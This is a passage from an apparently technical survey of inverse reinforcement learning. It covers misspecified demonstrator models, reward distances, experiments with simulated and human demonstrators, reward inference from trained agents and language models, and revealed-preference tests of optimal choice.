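*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2021), by Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, reverses the problem by having the analyst specify what the demonstrator ought to pursue and infer how it falls short, such as through biased beliefs or limited flexibility. They applied this to decisions about diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. The approach makes the normative assumption explicit, but if the doctors had another goal, such as sparing patients an unpleasant scan, the method would report it as a bias.

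Demonstrators who are still learning need a model of how they improve. In *Learning from a Learner* (2019), Jacq and colleagues assume that each new policy is a noisy improvement on the last, with

πₙₑₓₜ(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α)

where Q is calculated for the old policy. The analyst has watched the old policy and can read differences in its action values from the new one, so even a clumsy beginner reveals something about the reward. An analyst who instead treated all of the beginner's attempts as the work of one noisy expert would count early ignorance as preference.

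### Declaring how bad each demonstrator is

A further option is to say how far each demonstrator falls short without saying why. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for groups of imperfect demonstrators. They describe demonstrator k by its occupancy dₖ, the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair, so that its return under a reward r is the sum r·dₖ. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 over all pairs. The analyst declares a level εₖ for each demonstrator, and a reward is feasible if

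(highest return under r) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every k

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can only shrink. Even poor demonstrators can be enough if their mistakes differ. In a simulated 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew one shortcut and ignored the rest. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a soft-optimal model fitted to the same data, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that model gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, and 19 of the 20 ignore any given shortcut.

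They found a similar gap when they fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic problems with five tools and five demonstrators, each competent with only one tool. Their method scored the correct response above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average. The soft-optimal model did so 32% of the time, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would get.

These results depend partly on the declared levels, so it matters whether data could show that a level is false. In the basic version no data can, because a constant reward satisfies any level the analyst declares. So the feasible sets of different demonstrators always overlap at that reward, even if the demonstrators do opposite things and the analyst declares them all perfect.

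A false level can therefore exclude the true rewards without any warning. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 1 and 0, and a demonstrator always takes the second. The demonstrator's true shortfall is 1. If the analyst declares 0.1, the better action can have a reward of at most 0.55, which excludes the true rewards but leaves many others feasible. Kim and colleagues assume that no declared level excludes the true rewards. When the levels are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data and violations of the constraints. The validation data may reveal a false level, but the basic constraints won't, because they can always be satisfied.

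A conflict can arise when the analyst adds information that rules out indifference. Kim and colleagues consider known performance gaps, such as a coach's judgement that the expert beats the novice by at least 0.2. If the analyst has also declared the novice to be within 0.1 of the best, no reward satisfies both claims, since the expert can't be better than the best possible policy. Gaps add up along a chain, so the same contradiction follows if the expert beats an intermediate player by at least 0.1 and that player beats the novice by at least 0.1.

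These contradictions are between two things people have said, but behaviour can also contradict a claimed gap. Because the rewards add up to 1, the difference in return between two demonstrators can't exceed the largest difference between their occupancies on any one state-action pair. If the shares of time the expert and the novice spend on each pair never differ by more than 0.05, no such reward can produce a gap of 0.2.

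Another of their additions, a penalty on state-action pairs that nobody visited, is less useful as a test. It requires each unvisited action to be worse than the best available action by some margin, but a reward for "whatever the demonstrators did" can still meet this requirement. If a total reward of one is divided equally among the visited pairs and all other pairs get zero, the requirement holds for any margin up to one over the number of visited pairs.

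### Wrong models that do no harm

All of these models are simplifications, so an analyst needs to know how much a wrong one distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formally define when a model is robust to such an error. Let f be the assumed model and g the way the demonstrator really turns rewards into policies. The analyst sees g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and infers some R with f(R) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if, for every R*, every R inferred this way is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f.

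Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that the ranking stays the same only under potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering its expected reward. Their main lemma then says that f is robust to a different g if and only if

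g(R) = f(t(R))

for some t that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the demonstrator must behave exactly as the model says, but for a harmlessly altered reward.

This lemma implies that a wrong noise level is harmless. A demonstrator with twice the assumed β behaves like one with the assumed β and twice the reward, and doubling a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies. The same is true of α under soft optimality. If the analyst only needs the right optimal policies, Boltzmann rationality is also robust to any noisy demonstrator whose most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones, however it distributes its mistakes. Under strict optimality, if the analyst reads the actions taken as the complete set of optimal ones, any departure from that assumption leads to a reward with different optimal policies.

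Confusing the two noisy models can reverse the inferred order of rewards. In the corridor example, suppose the single exit gives a reward of 1.5 and each of the paired exits gives 1, with a noise level of 1 and γ close to 1. The single exit is better, but a soft-optimal demonstrator values the room with two exits at 1 + log 2, or 1.69, and heads there about 55% of the time. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will wrongly conclude that the paired exits give more reward than the single one.

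### The STARC distance

Two rewards are either equivalent or not, so Skalse and Abate also measure how wrong an inferred reward is. Ordinary distance between lists of rewards is a poor measure of this. They point out that a reward and a hundred times that reward are far apart but rank policies identically, and that a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

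Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. It first replaces each reward with a standard representative, which is the same for all rewards that differ by shaping or by moving reward between an action's outcomes. One way to build it is to fix a reference policy with values V and calculate each action's advantage over that policy:

C(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

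It then divides C by its length, ‖C‖, to remove the scale (a C of zero stays as it is). The distance between two rewards is the distance between the results:

d(R₁, R₂) = ‖ C₁/‖C₁‖ − C₂/‖C₂‖ ‖

In the two-room world, with γ = 0.5 and a reference policy that chooses at random, the original reward gives moving from A and staying in B an advantage of 0.25 each, and the other two actions −0.25. Dividing the vector of four advantages by its length, 0.5, gives values of 0.5 and −0.5. The reward shaped with a potential of 10 in B gives the same values, so its distance from the original is 0. The negative of the original is 2 away, the maximum. The reward with −1,000 for leaving B has the same optimal policy as the original but is about 1.05 away, because it ranks the other policies differently.

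Skalse and Abate prove that a STARC distance between two rewards gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, the most that someone could lose by optimising one reward when the other is true. Any other distance with this property agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

By this measure, Skalse and Abate find that even slight errors in the discount factor or the transition law can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The two rooms show how. The demonstrator is soft-optimal with α = 1, γ = 0.5 and the original reward, and it heads for B 62% of the time from either room. The analyst gets everything right except the discount factor, which they take to be 0.51. One reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly under that assumption is

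A, stay: 0

A, move: −50.5

B, stay: 49.5

B, move: 100

At γ = 0.51, the future value of being in B just outweighs the reward lost in getting there, but at the true value of 0.5 it doesn't. A demonstrator with this reward and the true discount factor would head for A 62% of the time, and this reward is at the maximum STARC distance of 2 from the true one.

The large numbers come from potential shaping. With a potential of −100 in B, shaping subtracts γ × 100 from the reward for any action that leads there. The analyst's γ is 0.01 too high, so they subtract 0.01 × 100 = 1 more than they would with the true γ, which turns a preference of 0.5 for B into one of 0.5 for A. Shaping doesn't change behaviour when the analyst has the right γ, so the data don't limit the size of the potential. A smaller error in γ can therefore reverse the preference by the same amount if the potential is further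 from zero.

A wrong transition law creates a similar gap if rewards can depend on where an action leads. Suppose the button for moving out of A jams once in 1,000 presses, but the analyst believes it never does. A reward of −10,000 for pressing the button and staying in A fits the analyst's model, because the model gives that event zero probability. Under the true law, this penalty lowers the expected reward for pressing the button by 10, and staying in A becomes the better plan.

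### A bound on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they start with a negative result. When actions are continuous, for any dataset and any assumed model there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model but still leads the analyst to infer a badly wrong reward. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. If their reward favours low numbers, they also greatly overvalue a tiny interval around one high number. The analyst has seen them choose only that high number, and so infers that they like high numbers.

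This demonstrator is contrived. The observed number is the most likely one in the sense that the probability density peaks there, but the interval is so narrow that the demonstrator almost never picks anything in it. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that exclude such cases. They write the reward in terms of a few parameters θ and prove that

average of ‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ′ is what the analyst infers with the assumed model, and θ* is what they would infer from the same data with the correct one. D measures how much the demonstrator's real choice probabilities differ from the model's, given the true reward and averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. As the model improves, D shrinks and the guarantee gets tighter.

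The constant c comes from strong log-concavity, the assumption that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards by at least c as θ varies. With unlimited data, the analyst picks the θ′ that fits best, and because of the curvature, any other θ fits worse by at least c/2 times its squared distance from θ′. The true θ* fits at most D worse than a perfect model, and so at most D worse than θ′. The squared distance between θ* and θ′ is therefore at most 2D/c.

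The strength of this guarantee depends on c. If the demonstrator chooses between two options and θ is the difference in their rewards, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. For differences between −1 and 1 in units of noise, c is about 0.2 and the multiplier 2/c is about 10. For differences up to 10, the multiplier is about 44,000, because a demonstrator who almost never makes mistakes gives little evidence of how strong its preference is.

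Strong log-concavity can also fail outright. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is optimal when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between, so raising the reward first makes going up unattractive and then makes it attractive again. Taken literally, the condition must hold in every state, including one where the demonstrator is trapped and its choices can't depend on the reward. The short argument above needs the condition to hold only on average over the states visited.

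They then tested whether reward errors stay small in practice. In three simulated grids, a demonstrator could walk past lava squares to a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. It slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated the slipping, and others were too short-sighted. In a simulated moon-landing game, where the unknown was the position of the landing pad, some demonstrators misjudged the engine's power and others had not finished learning to fly. In every case, the reward error grew smoothly with the difference between model and demonstrator.

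For the test with real people, Hong and colleagues collected landings from ten players and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. When the assumed model mixed near-optimal play with the imitation policy, the inferred position became more accurate as the imitation policy's share rose.

This is encouraging, but the mixture approaches the correct model by construction, and a researcher improving a theory of human behaviour has no such guarantee. The analyst also had only one unknown number to infer in each experiment, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so nothing like potential shaping could arise.

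### Why the two analyses disagree

The disagreement has a precedent. Hong and colleagues mention that statisticians had found Bayesian inference unstable under small changes to a model by one measure of distance and stable by another. The measures differ here too, but the first difference is in which rewards the analyst may infer.

Suppose the analyst of the two rooms still assumes 0.51 but allows only a reward for being in B, somewhere between −1 and 1. They infer 0.98 where the truth is 1. Hong and colleagues' theorem limits the error to about 0.02, which is almost exactly the error that occurs. (Their separate formula for discount errors is much looser. It uses only the two discount factors, the number of actions and the largest possible reward, and here it would allow a squared error of more than 5, when the largest possible one is 4.)

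The theorem no longer applies when each room and action has its own free reward. Shaping changes the reward without changing any choice probability, so the curvature in that direction is zero and no positive c exists. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward because they regard identifiability as a separate issue. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity should hold. The discount example supports them, because the unidentified part of the reward turns an error of 0.01 into a reversed preference.

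Hong and colleagues also limit the size of rewards, which Skalse and Abate don't. If every reward in the two rooms must lie between −1 and 1, the analyst can't use a potential anywhere near −100. Every reward that fits the behaviour under γ = 0.51 then still favours B by at least 0.48, compared with the true 0.5. The limit is therefore enough to make this particular mistake harmless, even though the reward isn't unique. But behaviour can't justify the limit, because the demonstrator would act the same way if its true reward contained an enormous potential. The analyst needs other grounds for believing that the penalty for moving between rooms isn't 50 times the reward for a step in B.

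Even when the reward is unique and limited in size, the two distances can lead to opposite conclusions. A soft-optimal demonstrator heads to B 50.1% of the time if being there is worth 0.01 per step, and 49.9% of the time if it is worth −0.01. A tiny error in the model could make an analyst mistake one reward for the other. The squared error that Hong and colleagues use would then be 0.0004, while the STARC distance would be 2, its maximum.

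Which verdict matters depends on how much the demonstrator has at stake, which the rewards here don't show because they are measured in units of noise. A demonstrator who heads for B 50.1% of the time may hardly care which room it is in, in which case a helper who locks it in A does little harm. But the demonstrator would choose B just as often if it cared a great deal and pressed the buttons almost at random.

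## Experiments with demonstrators whose reward is known

A researcher who builds an artificial demonstrator knows its reward and how prone it is to error. The researcher chooses a reward, has the demonstrator act on it, gives an inference method the behaviour but not the reward, and compares the inferred reward with the original. This is the only setting in which researchers can directly measure the error of an inferred reward.

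*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses simulated people instead of volunteers because experimenters can't assign a volunteer a bias and don't know a volunteer's true reward. Real people also have many biases at once, some still undiscovered. Experimenters could ask volunteers about their rewards, but they would then have to assume how biases affect the answers, and a mistake in those assumptions would go unnoticed.

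### Simulated people with chosen biases

Chan and colleagues create each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation. Replacing the maximum with a softened version gives a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Changing the transition probabilities gives an optimist, who overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Limiting planning to a few steps ahead gives a myopic demonstrator.

The first experiment used 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Leaving any of three states gave a reward, and each of these three rewards had four possible values, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate combinations. The analyst knew the demonstrator's exact bias, watched up to 30 steps and updated the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule. The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the analyst's final probability for the true candidate, averaged over trials. Lower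 is better, and giving all 64 candidates equal probability scores log 64, or 4.16.

Chan and colleagues found that every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses led, at some strength, to better inference than perfect rationality did. Optimism led to the best inference. The researchers had expected perfectly rational behaviour to be the most informative.

One of their grids shows how a demonstrator's bias can help in inferring the reward. The grid has a large reward, a small reward and a hole to avoid. A rational demonstrator always makes a detour to the large reward, whether the small one is worth 1 or 0. A demonstrator who plans only five steps ahead goes for the small reward only if it is worth 1, so this demonstrator's path shows which value the small reward has.

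They also prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can fully reveal a reward that rational behaviour reveals nothing about. Suppose one action gives a reward of θ, an unknown positive whole number, and the other gives 0. A rational demonstrator always takes the first, whatever θ is. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 88% if θ is 2. The analyst must already know β to infer θ from these frequencies, and reliably telling a θ of 5 from a θ of 6 takes thousands of choices.

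The last test simulated a car merging into a lane between two slower cars. The four candidate rewards differed in how much weight they gave to keeping up speed. Assigning equal probability to all four scores log 4, or 1.386.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Return from the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
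| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so the analyst learned almost nothing about the reward. The more short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if their reward gave enough weight to speed. The last two columns come from a second method, which returns a single best estimate. A similarity of 1 means the inferred weights are in the right proportions, and a return of 1 is the best possible. These figures make the method look better than it is, because Chan and colleagues started its search at the true weights to stop it getting stuck.

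The weights inferred from the seven-step driver were badly wrong, but a car that optimised them still got 86% of the best possible return. An experimenter who scored only the driving would have missed most of the error in the weights.

Chan and colleagues compared a rational demonstrator with demonstrators who had each bias at its most informative strength, which they picked after seeing the results. They therefore showed that some biased demonstrators are more informative than rational ones, but not that people with typical human biases are. They suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would at least let someone choose the bias.

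Their results were much less encouraging when the analyst wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality for demonstrators with other biases. Inference could then be worse than ignoring the behaviour altogether. Log loss penalises confident mistakes, so an analyst who gives the true reward a probability of one in 1,000 has a loss of 6.9, compared with 4.16 for guessing. In one grid, a myopic demonstrator goes to a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further off. The analyst assumes the demonstrator saw both, and infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

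An analyst with a roughly correct model of the demonstrator's bias often inferred the reward much more accurately than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This held when the analyst knew the type of bias but not its strength, and when the analyst mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting or the reverse. The result fits Hong and colleagues' finding that the reward error grew smoothly with the error in the model. However, Chan and colleagues say that an analyst needs a precise model to infer more from a biased demonstrator than from a rational one.

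### Learning the bias from data

An analyst who doesn't know the demonstrator's bias could try to learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An analyst who assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

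Shah and colleagues simulated 12 demonstrators in 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Six had no noise: an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where its moves would take it. The other six were the same demonstrators with Boltzmann noise added.

The planner was a neural network that takes a grid and a reward and returns a policy. One method trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then searched for the rewards that made it reproduce 1,000 further policies. Another method, which had no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. For comparison, other methods trained the network to be optimal or Boltzmann-rational and did not adjust it afterwards.

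The score is the return from planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. These are averages over each group of six, calculated from the published results for each demonstrator:

| Method | Noise-free demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 |
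| Network, learned with the rewards from an optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Network, learned with the rewards from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation, assumed nearly optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 |

The learned planners did well in both columns, while each fixed assumption did much worse in one of them. But for the six noise-free demonstrators, learning from known rewards did no better than assuming optimality, even though five of them were biased. Shah and colleagues think this is because a biased demonstrator that eventually reaches the best square still reveals which square is best. Anyone who knows this can score well by going there and staying, even if they have misjudged the other six squares.

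Shah and colleagues conclude that using a neural network in place of an exact calculation lowers performance much more than learning the bias raises it. Their results support this for noise-free demonstrators, where the exact calculation scored about nine points more than the learned planners. But for noisy demonstrators, the planner learned from known rewards scored almost twice as much as the exact calculation. An exact calculation that assumed the right amount of noise might have scored higher still.

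The method that learned everything from scratch was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do, but it recovered 2.6% of the possible return for every one of the 12. This suggests that the rewards it inferred were unrelated to what the demonstrators wanted.

Shah and colleagues tested prediction in new grids with the same rewards but different wall positions. For the optimal demonstrator, the method that started from scratch predicted 72% of actions, the planner learned from known rewards predicted 62%, and the exact calculation predicted 26%. High accuracy is difficult for any method because several actions are often equally good. The ranking was reversed for the share of return recovered, which was 3% for the method that started from scratch, 87% for the learned planner, and 98% for the exact calculation.

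The no-free-lunch theorem explains how this can happen. When the analyst fits the planner and the reward together, errors in one can cancel errors in the other, so correct predictions, even in a changed environment, are weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

### Behaviour with labelled goals

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer the reward directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples of behaviour labelled with the true reward. The behaviour can then be anything that depends on the goal, including a gesture that isn't an attempt to achieve it.

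The demonstrator was a simulated robot arm. In the standard version, the network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In one experiment the hand reached for the wrong place, which in the extreme case was the mirror image of the goal. No analyst could tell such a robot from one whose goal is the mirror-image position without reward labels. The network used the labels to learn to correct for the reversal, and the resulting policies were nearly optimal.

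In the hardest version, the hand drew a circle around a wrong position. Schwarzer and colleagues scored the resulting policies by how close the hand stayed to the goal, with 1 for staying at the goal throughout and 0 for staying as far away as at the start. Their method scored 0.930, compared with 0.957 for a policy trained on the true reward. Adversarial IRL scored −1.58, which means it moved the hand further away. But adversarial IRL had no labels, so the gap between it and their method mostly reflects the benefit of having labels. Cutting the labels from 12.8 million to 8,000 lowered their method's score to 0.495.

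The labels take the place of a normative assumption. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities come from the training examples, so a new demonstrator has to behave like those in the examples. If every arm in training reached for the mirror image of its goal and a new arm reached straight for its goal, the network would infer a goal on the wrong side, and nothing in its output would reveal the mistake.

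Somebody would have to supply the labels for people in everyday life. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest giving people tasks with known rewards, having human labellers judge the goals, or estimating rewards from speech and facial expressions. Any systematic mistake in those judgements would become part of the inferred rewards.

### Professional tennis servers

People have something like a known reward when they play a game whose rules fix the payoff. A tennis server, for example, either wins or loses the service game. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) used records of professional matches to test whether servers choose serve directions that maximize their chance of winning.

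A tennis server aims to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body, and has to be unpredictable. If both players play optimally, all three directions must give the server the same chance of winning the game from any given position, because otherwise the server would gain by using the best one more often. For ten pairings of elite men, such as Nadal serving to Djokovic, Anderson and colleagues estimated how often each kind of serve went in and won the point, given the score and the directions of the last two first serves. For most pairings, they rejected the hypothesis that the three directions gave the server equal chances of winning the game.

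They then calculated the server's best strategy if the receiver didn't adapt. With that strategy, Nadal's estimated chance of winning a service game against Djokovic rose from 71% to 92%, and Federer's against Nadal from 83% to 89%. Small advantages build up under tennis scoring, so raising the share of points a player wins on serve from 50% to 55% raises the share of service games won from 50% to 62%.

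An analyst who assumed that these players were optimal would have drawn wrong conclusions, which would vary with the analyst's other assumptions. One option is to assume that the reward is winning the game and infer the servers' beliefs. Anderson and colleagues fitted this model too, with a little random noise. The model can explain why servers mix directions only if all three seem about equally good to them, and it achieves this by attributing overly pessimistic beliefs to them. It implied that Nadal would win 64% of his service games against Federer, but he won 79%. A statistical test rejected the model for nine of the ten pairings.

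Suppose instead that the analyst assumed correct beliefs and inferred the reward. On the first serve of a game against Djokovic, Murray had an estimated 73.5% chance of winning the game if he served left and 70.3% if he served right. He used both. If he was optimal, serving right must have been worth about three percentage points of a game to him for its own sake, so the analyst would credit him with a taste for it. (The difference at this one score is within the margin of error, but a joint test over six scores rejected equality for Murray.)

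The analyst could also have compared several possible goals by how well they fit. "Win this point" fitted best for four pairings, "win this serve" for three and "win the game" for only one. For the other two, a purely statistical description fitted better than any goal. Nadal clearly cares about winning games, and Anderson and colleagues interpret the models as different degrees of foresight. But a short-sighted player who wants to win the game makes the same choices as a player who only wants the next point, so we need the rules of tennis to tell them apart.

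The evidence that the players are suboptimal is disputed. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, 2023) examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit the theory very closely. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of the difference in results to the directions of previous serves, which earlier tests ignored. When they left previous directions out of their own test of individual points, they rejected equality for two pairings instead of nine. But in eight of the ten pairings, they couldn't show that previous directions affect the outcome of a serve.

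The size of the possible gains is also uncertain, because a strategy picked for looking best in noisy estimates will usually do worse in reality than the estimates suggest. Anderson and colleagues checked for this by trying the strategy on random variations of their estimates, but those variations were centred on the same estimates that had produced it, so new matches would be a better test.

### Where a server is aiming

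An analyst who knows the payoff may still not know what the demonstrator chose to do. For example, a spectator sees where a serve lands but not where the player aimed. A serve aimed near the line is harder to return but more likely to miss, so the best place to aim depends on how accurate the player is.

Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, asked eight college players to choose the best places to aim, and an assistant marked these places on the court with tape. The players then hit 567 serves at the marks. In 57 of 64 combinations of player, first or second serve, and target area, the marks were closer to the lines than the centre of the actual serves was.

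Sandholtz and colleagues used each player's measured accuracy to calculate where he should have aimed. The centres of the actual serves were usually a little too close to the lines, but much nearer to the calculated optimum than the targets the players had marked. An analyst who treated the marked targets as the players' choices would therefore overestimate their willingness to take risks. Some players marked their targets in front of teammates, which may have made them bolder. The calculated optimum also depends on a separate model of how much each landing place is worth.

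### Trained models and their training rewards

An AI model trained by reinforcement learning is a convenient test demonstrator, because its developers know the training reward and can run the model as often as they like. But the model can end up pursuing something other than that reward, because training only pushes it towards behaviour that earned reward in the training environments. A simulated planner, by contrast, calculates its actions from the reward it is given.

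In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

The rewards "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's training behaviour equally well, so no IRL method could have chosen between them from the training levels alone. An experimenter who treated the training reward as the correct answer would mark "reach the end" as a mistake, although it predicts the agent's later behaviour better. An inferred reward may differ from the training reward because the inference failed or because the agent learned a different goal.

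With language models, the analyst also has to separate the effects of the reward from habits the model already had. Developers often fine-tune a model to maximise a reward r(x, y) for giving answer y to prompt x, minus a penalty, with weight α, for moving away from the starting model π₀. If this succeeds completely, the fine-tuned model π satisfies

α log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] = r(x, y) − c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. An analyst with access to both models could then calculate how much better one answer is than another.

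Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a polite answer eight times as often as a rude one. If the starting model gave them equally often, the polite answer's reward is higher by α log 8, or about 2.1α. If the starting model already favoured the polite answer by eight to one, the two rewards are equal. An analyst who sees only the fine-tuned model can't tell which case applies. Because real training stops short of the optimum, the formula gives the reward for which the finished model would be optimal, which may not be the one the developers used.

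Joselowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied IRL to language models fine-tuned to produce less toxic text. Their best inferred rewards predicted human preferences with over 80% accuracy, but they also found that behaviour didn't determine a unique reward. Many rewards could rank toxic text below harmless text, so this accuracy is limited evidence that the inferred reward is the model's goal. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) addresses this ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over rewards, so an auditor can see where the inference is unreliable.

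### From test demonstrators to real ones

A method that correctly infers known rewards will correctly infer unknown ones only if the real demonstrators resemble those in the test. Chan and colleagues mostly gave each demonstrator a single bias, while real people have many. The studies with simulated demonstrators also used environments simple enough for a researcher to write down.

Researchers can check part of this resemblance by comparing how simulated and real demonstrators behave, as Orsini and colleagues did. Skalse and Abate don't expect any model of human behaviour to be completely free of misspecification. Even a perfect match in behaviour wouldn't be enough, because the arm that reaches for the mirror image of its goal can move exactly like one that reaches straight for a different goal. A method tested on one kind of arm would give wrong results for the other.

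An analyst could instead learn a person's biases in tasks where the payoff is known, and apply them in tasks where it isn't. Shah and colleagues' first method does this. It assumes that the person plans the same way in both kinds of task, which they call a strong assumption because people may have different rules of thumb for different tasks. For example, Nadal's mistakes on serve, where everyone knows he wants to win, may be a poor guide to his mistakes in choosing tournaments, where nobody else knows how he weighs prize money against rest.

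## Statistical tests of whether choices are optimal for any reward

An analyst who doesn't know the demonstrator's reward can't measure the error of an inferred one, but can check whether any reward in a restricted class would make the observed choices optimal. Economists call this revealed preference testing. They call the reward a utility, and their usual demonstrator is a shopper dividing a budget among goods. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) contrasts this test with standard IRL, which assumes that a utility exists and estimates it.

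The method is older than IRL. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Samuelson proposed the first consistency condition in 1938 and Houthakker extended it to chains of choices in 1950. Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967, and Varian developed the testing procedures in 1982.

### Two baskets and two price lists

Suppose two shoppers, Carla and Dan, each spend 12 on apples and bread on Monday and again on Tuesday. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2. On Tuesday the prices are swapped.

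| | Monday's basket | Tuesday's basket | Tuesday's basket at Monday's prices | Monday's basket at Tuesday's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 8 apples, 2 loaves | 2 apples, 8 loaves | 18 | 18 |
| Dan | 2 apples, 5 loaves | 5 apples, 2 loaves | 9 | 9 |

On each day, Carla couldn't afford the basket she bought on the other day, so her choices can't conflict. Dan could have bought Tuesday's basket on Monday and had 3 left for more food. If more food is better, he must like Monday's basket more. By the same reasoning, his Tuesday purchase means he likes Tuesday's basket more, and no single utility can rank each basket above the other.

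The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) turns this into a rule for any number of goods and days. A shopper directly reveals a preference for one basket over another by buying it when the other costs no more. Preferences also carry along chains, so buying A over B and B over C reveals a preference for A over C. Write pⱼ for the prices on the day the shopper bought basket xⱼ. GARP requires that, if the shopper has revealed a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ,

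pⱼ·xᵢ ≥ pⱼ·xⱼ

When a consistent shopper buys the less preferred of two baskets, the preferred one isn't cheaper that day. Chains of preferences matter because a shopper can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without contradicting themselves over any single pair.

### Afriat's theorem

By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if the choices maximise some utility that rises with the amount of every good. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives a proof that goes through a third equivalent condition. There must be numbers uₖ, and positive numbers λₖ, that satisfy the following for every pair of days j and k:

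uⱼ − uₖ ≤ λₖ pₖ·(xⱼ − xₖ)

Here uₖ is the utility of the basket from day k, and λₖ is the utility that one more unit of money would have added that day. If each extra apple adds less utility than the last, switching to another basket can't add more utility than λₖ times the difference in cost.

For Dan, each basket costs 3 less than the one he bought, so the inequalities are

u(Tue) − u(Mon) ≤ −3λ(Mon)

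u(Mon) − u(Tue) ≤ −3λ(Tue)

The left sides add up to zero and the right sides to something negative, so no solution exists. For Carla the differences in cost are +6, and setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 works. A solution also provides a utility that fits the choices. For a apples and b loaves, Carla's is

U = the smaller of a + 2b − 12 and 2a + b − 12

On Monday she can't make the first expression larger than zero, and her basket makes U exactly zero. The same holds for the second expression on Tuesday.

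An analyst can check the inequalities with a linear program, as *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) notes, and doesn't need to guess a formula for the utility. The utility built from the program's solution always has diminishing or constant returns. So if any increasing utility fits a finite set of choices, one without increasing returns fits too, and the analyst can't tell from those choices whether the shopper's utility has increasing returns.

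### Where the content comes from

Any choices, including Dan's, would be optimal under a constant utility. The analyst rules out that explanation by assuming, before seeing what Dan buys, that more is better.

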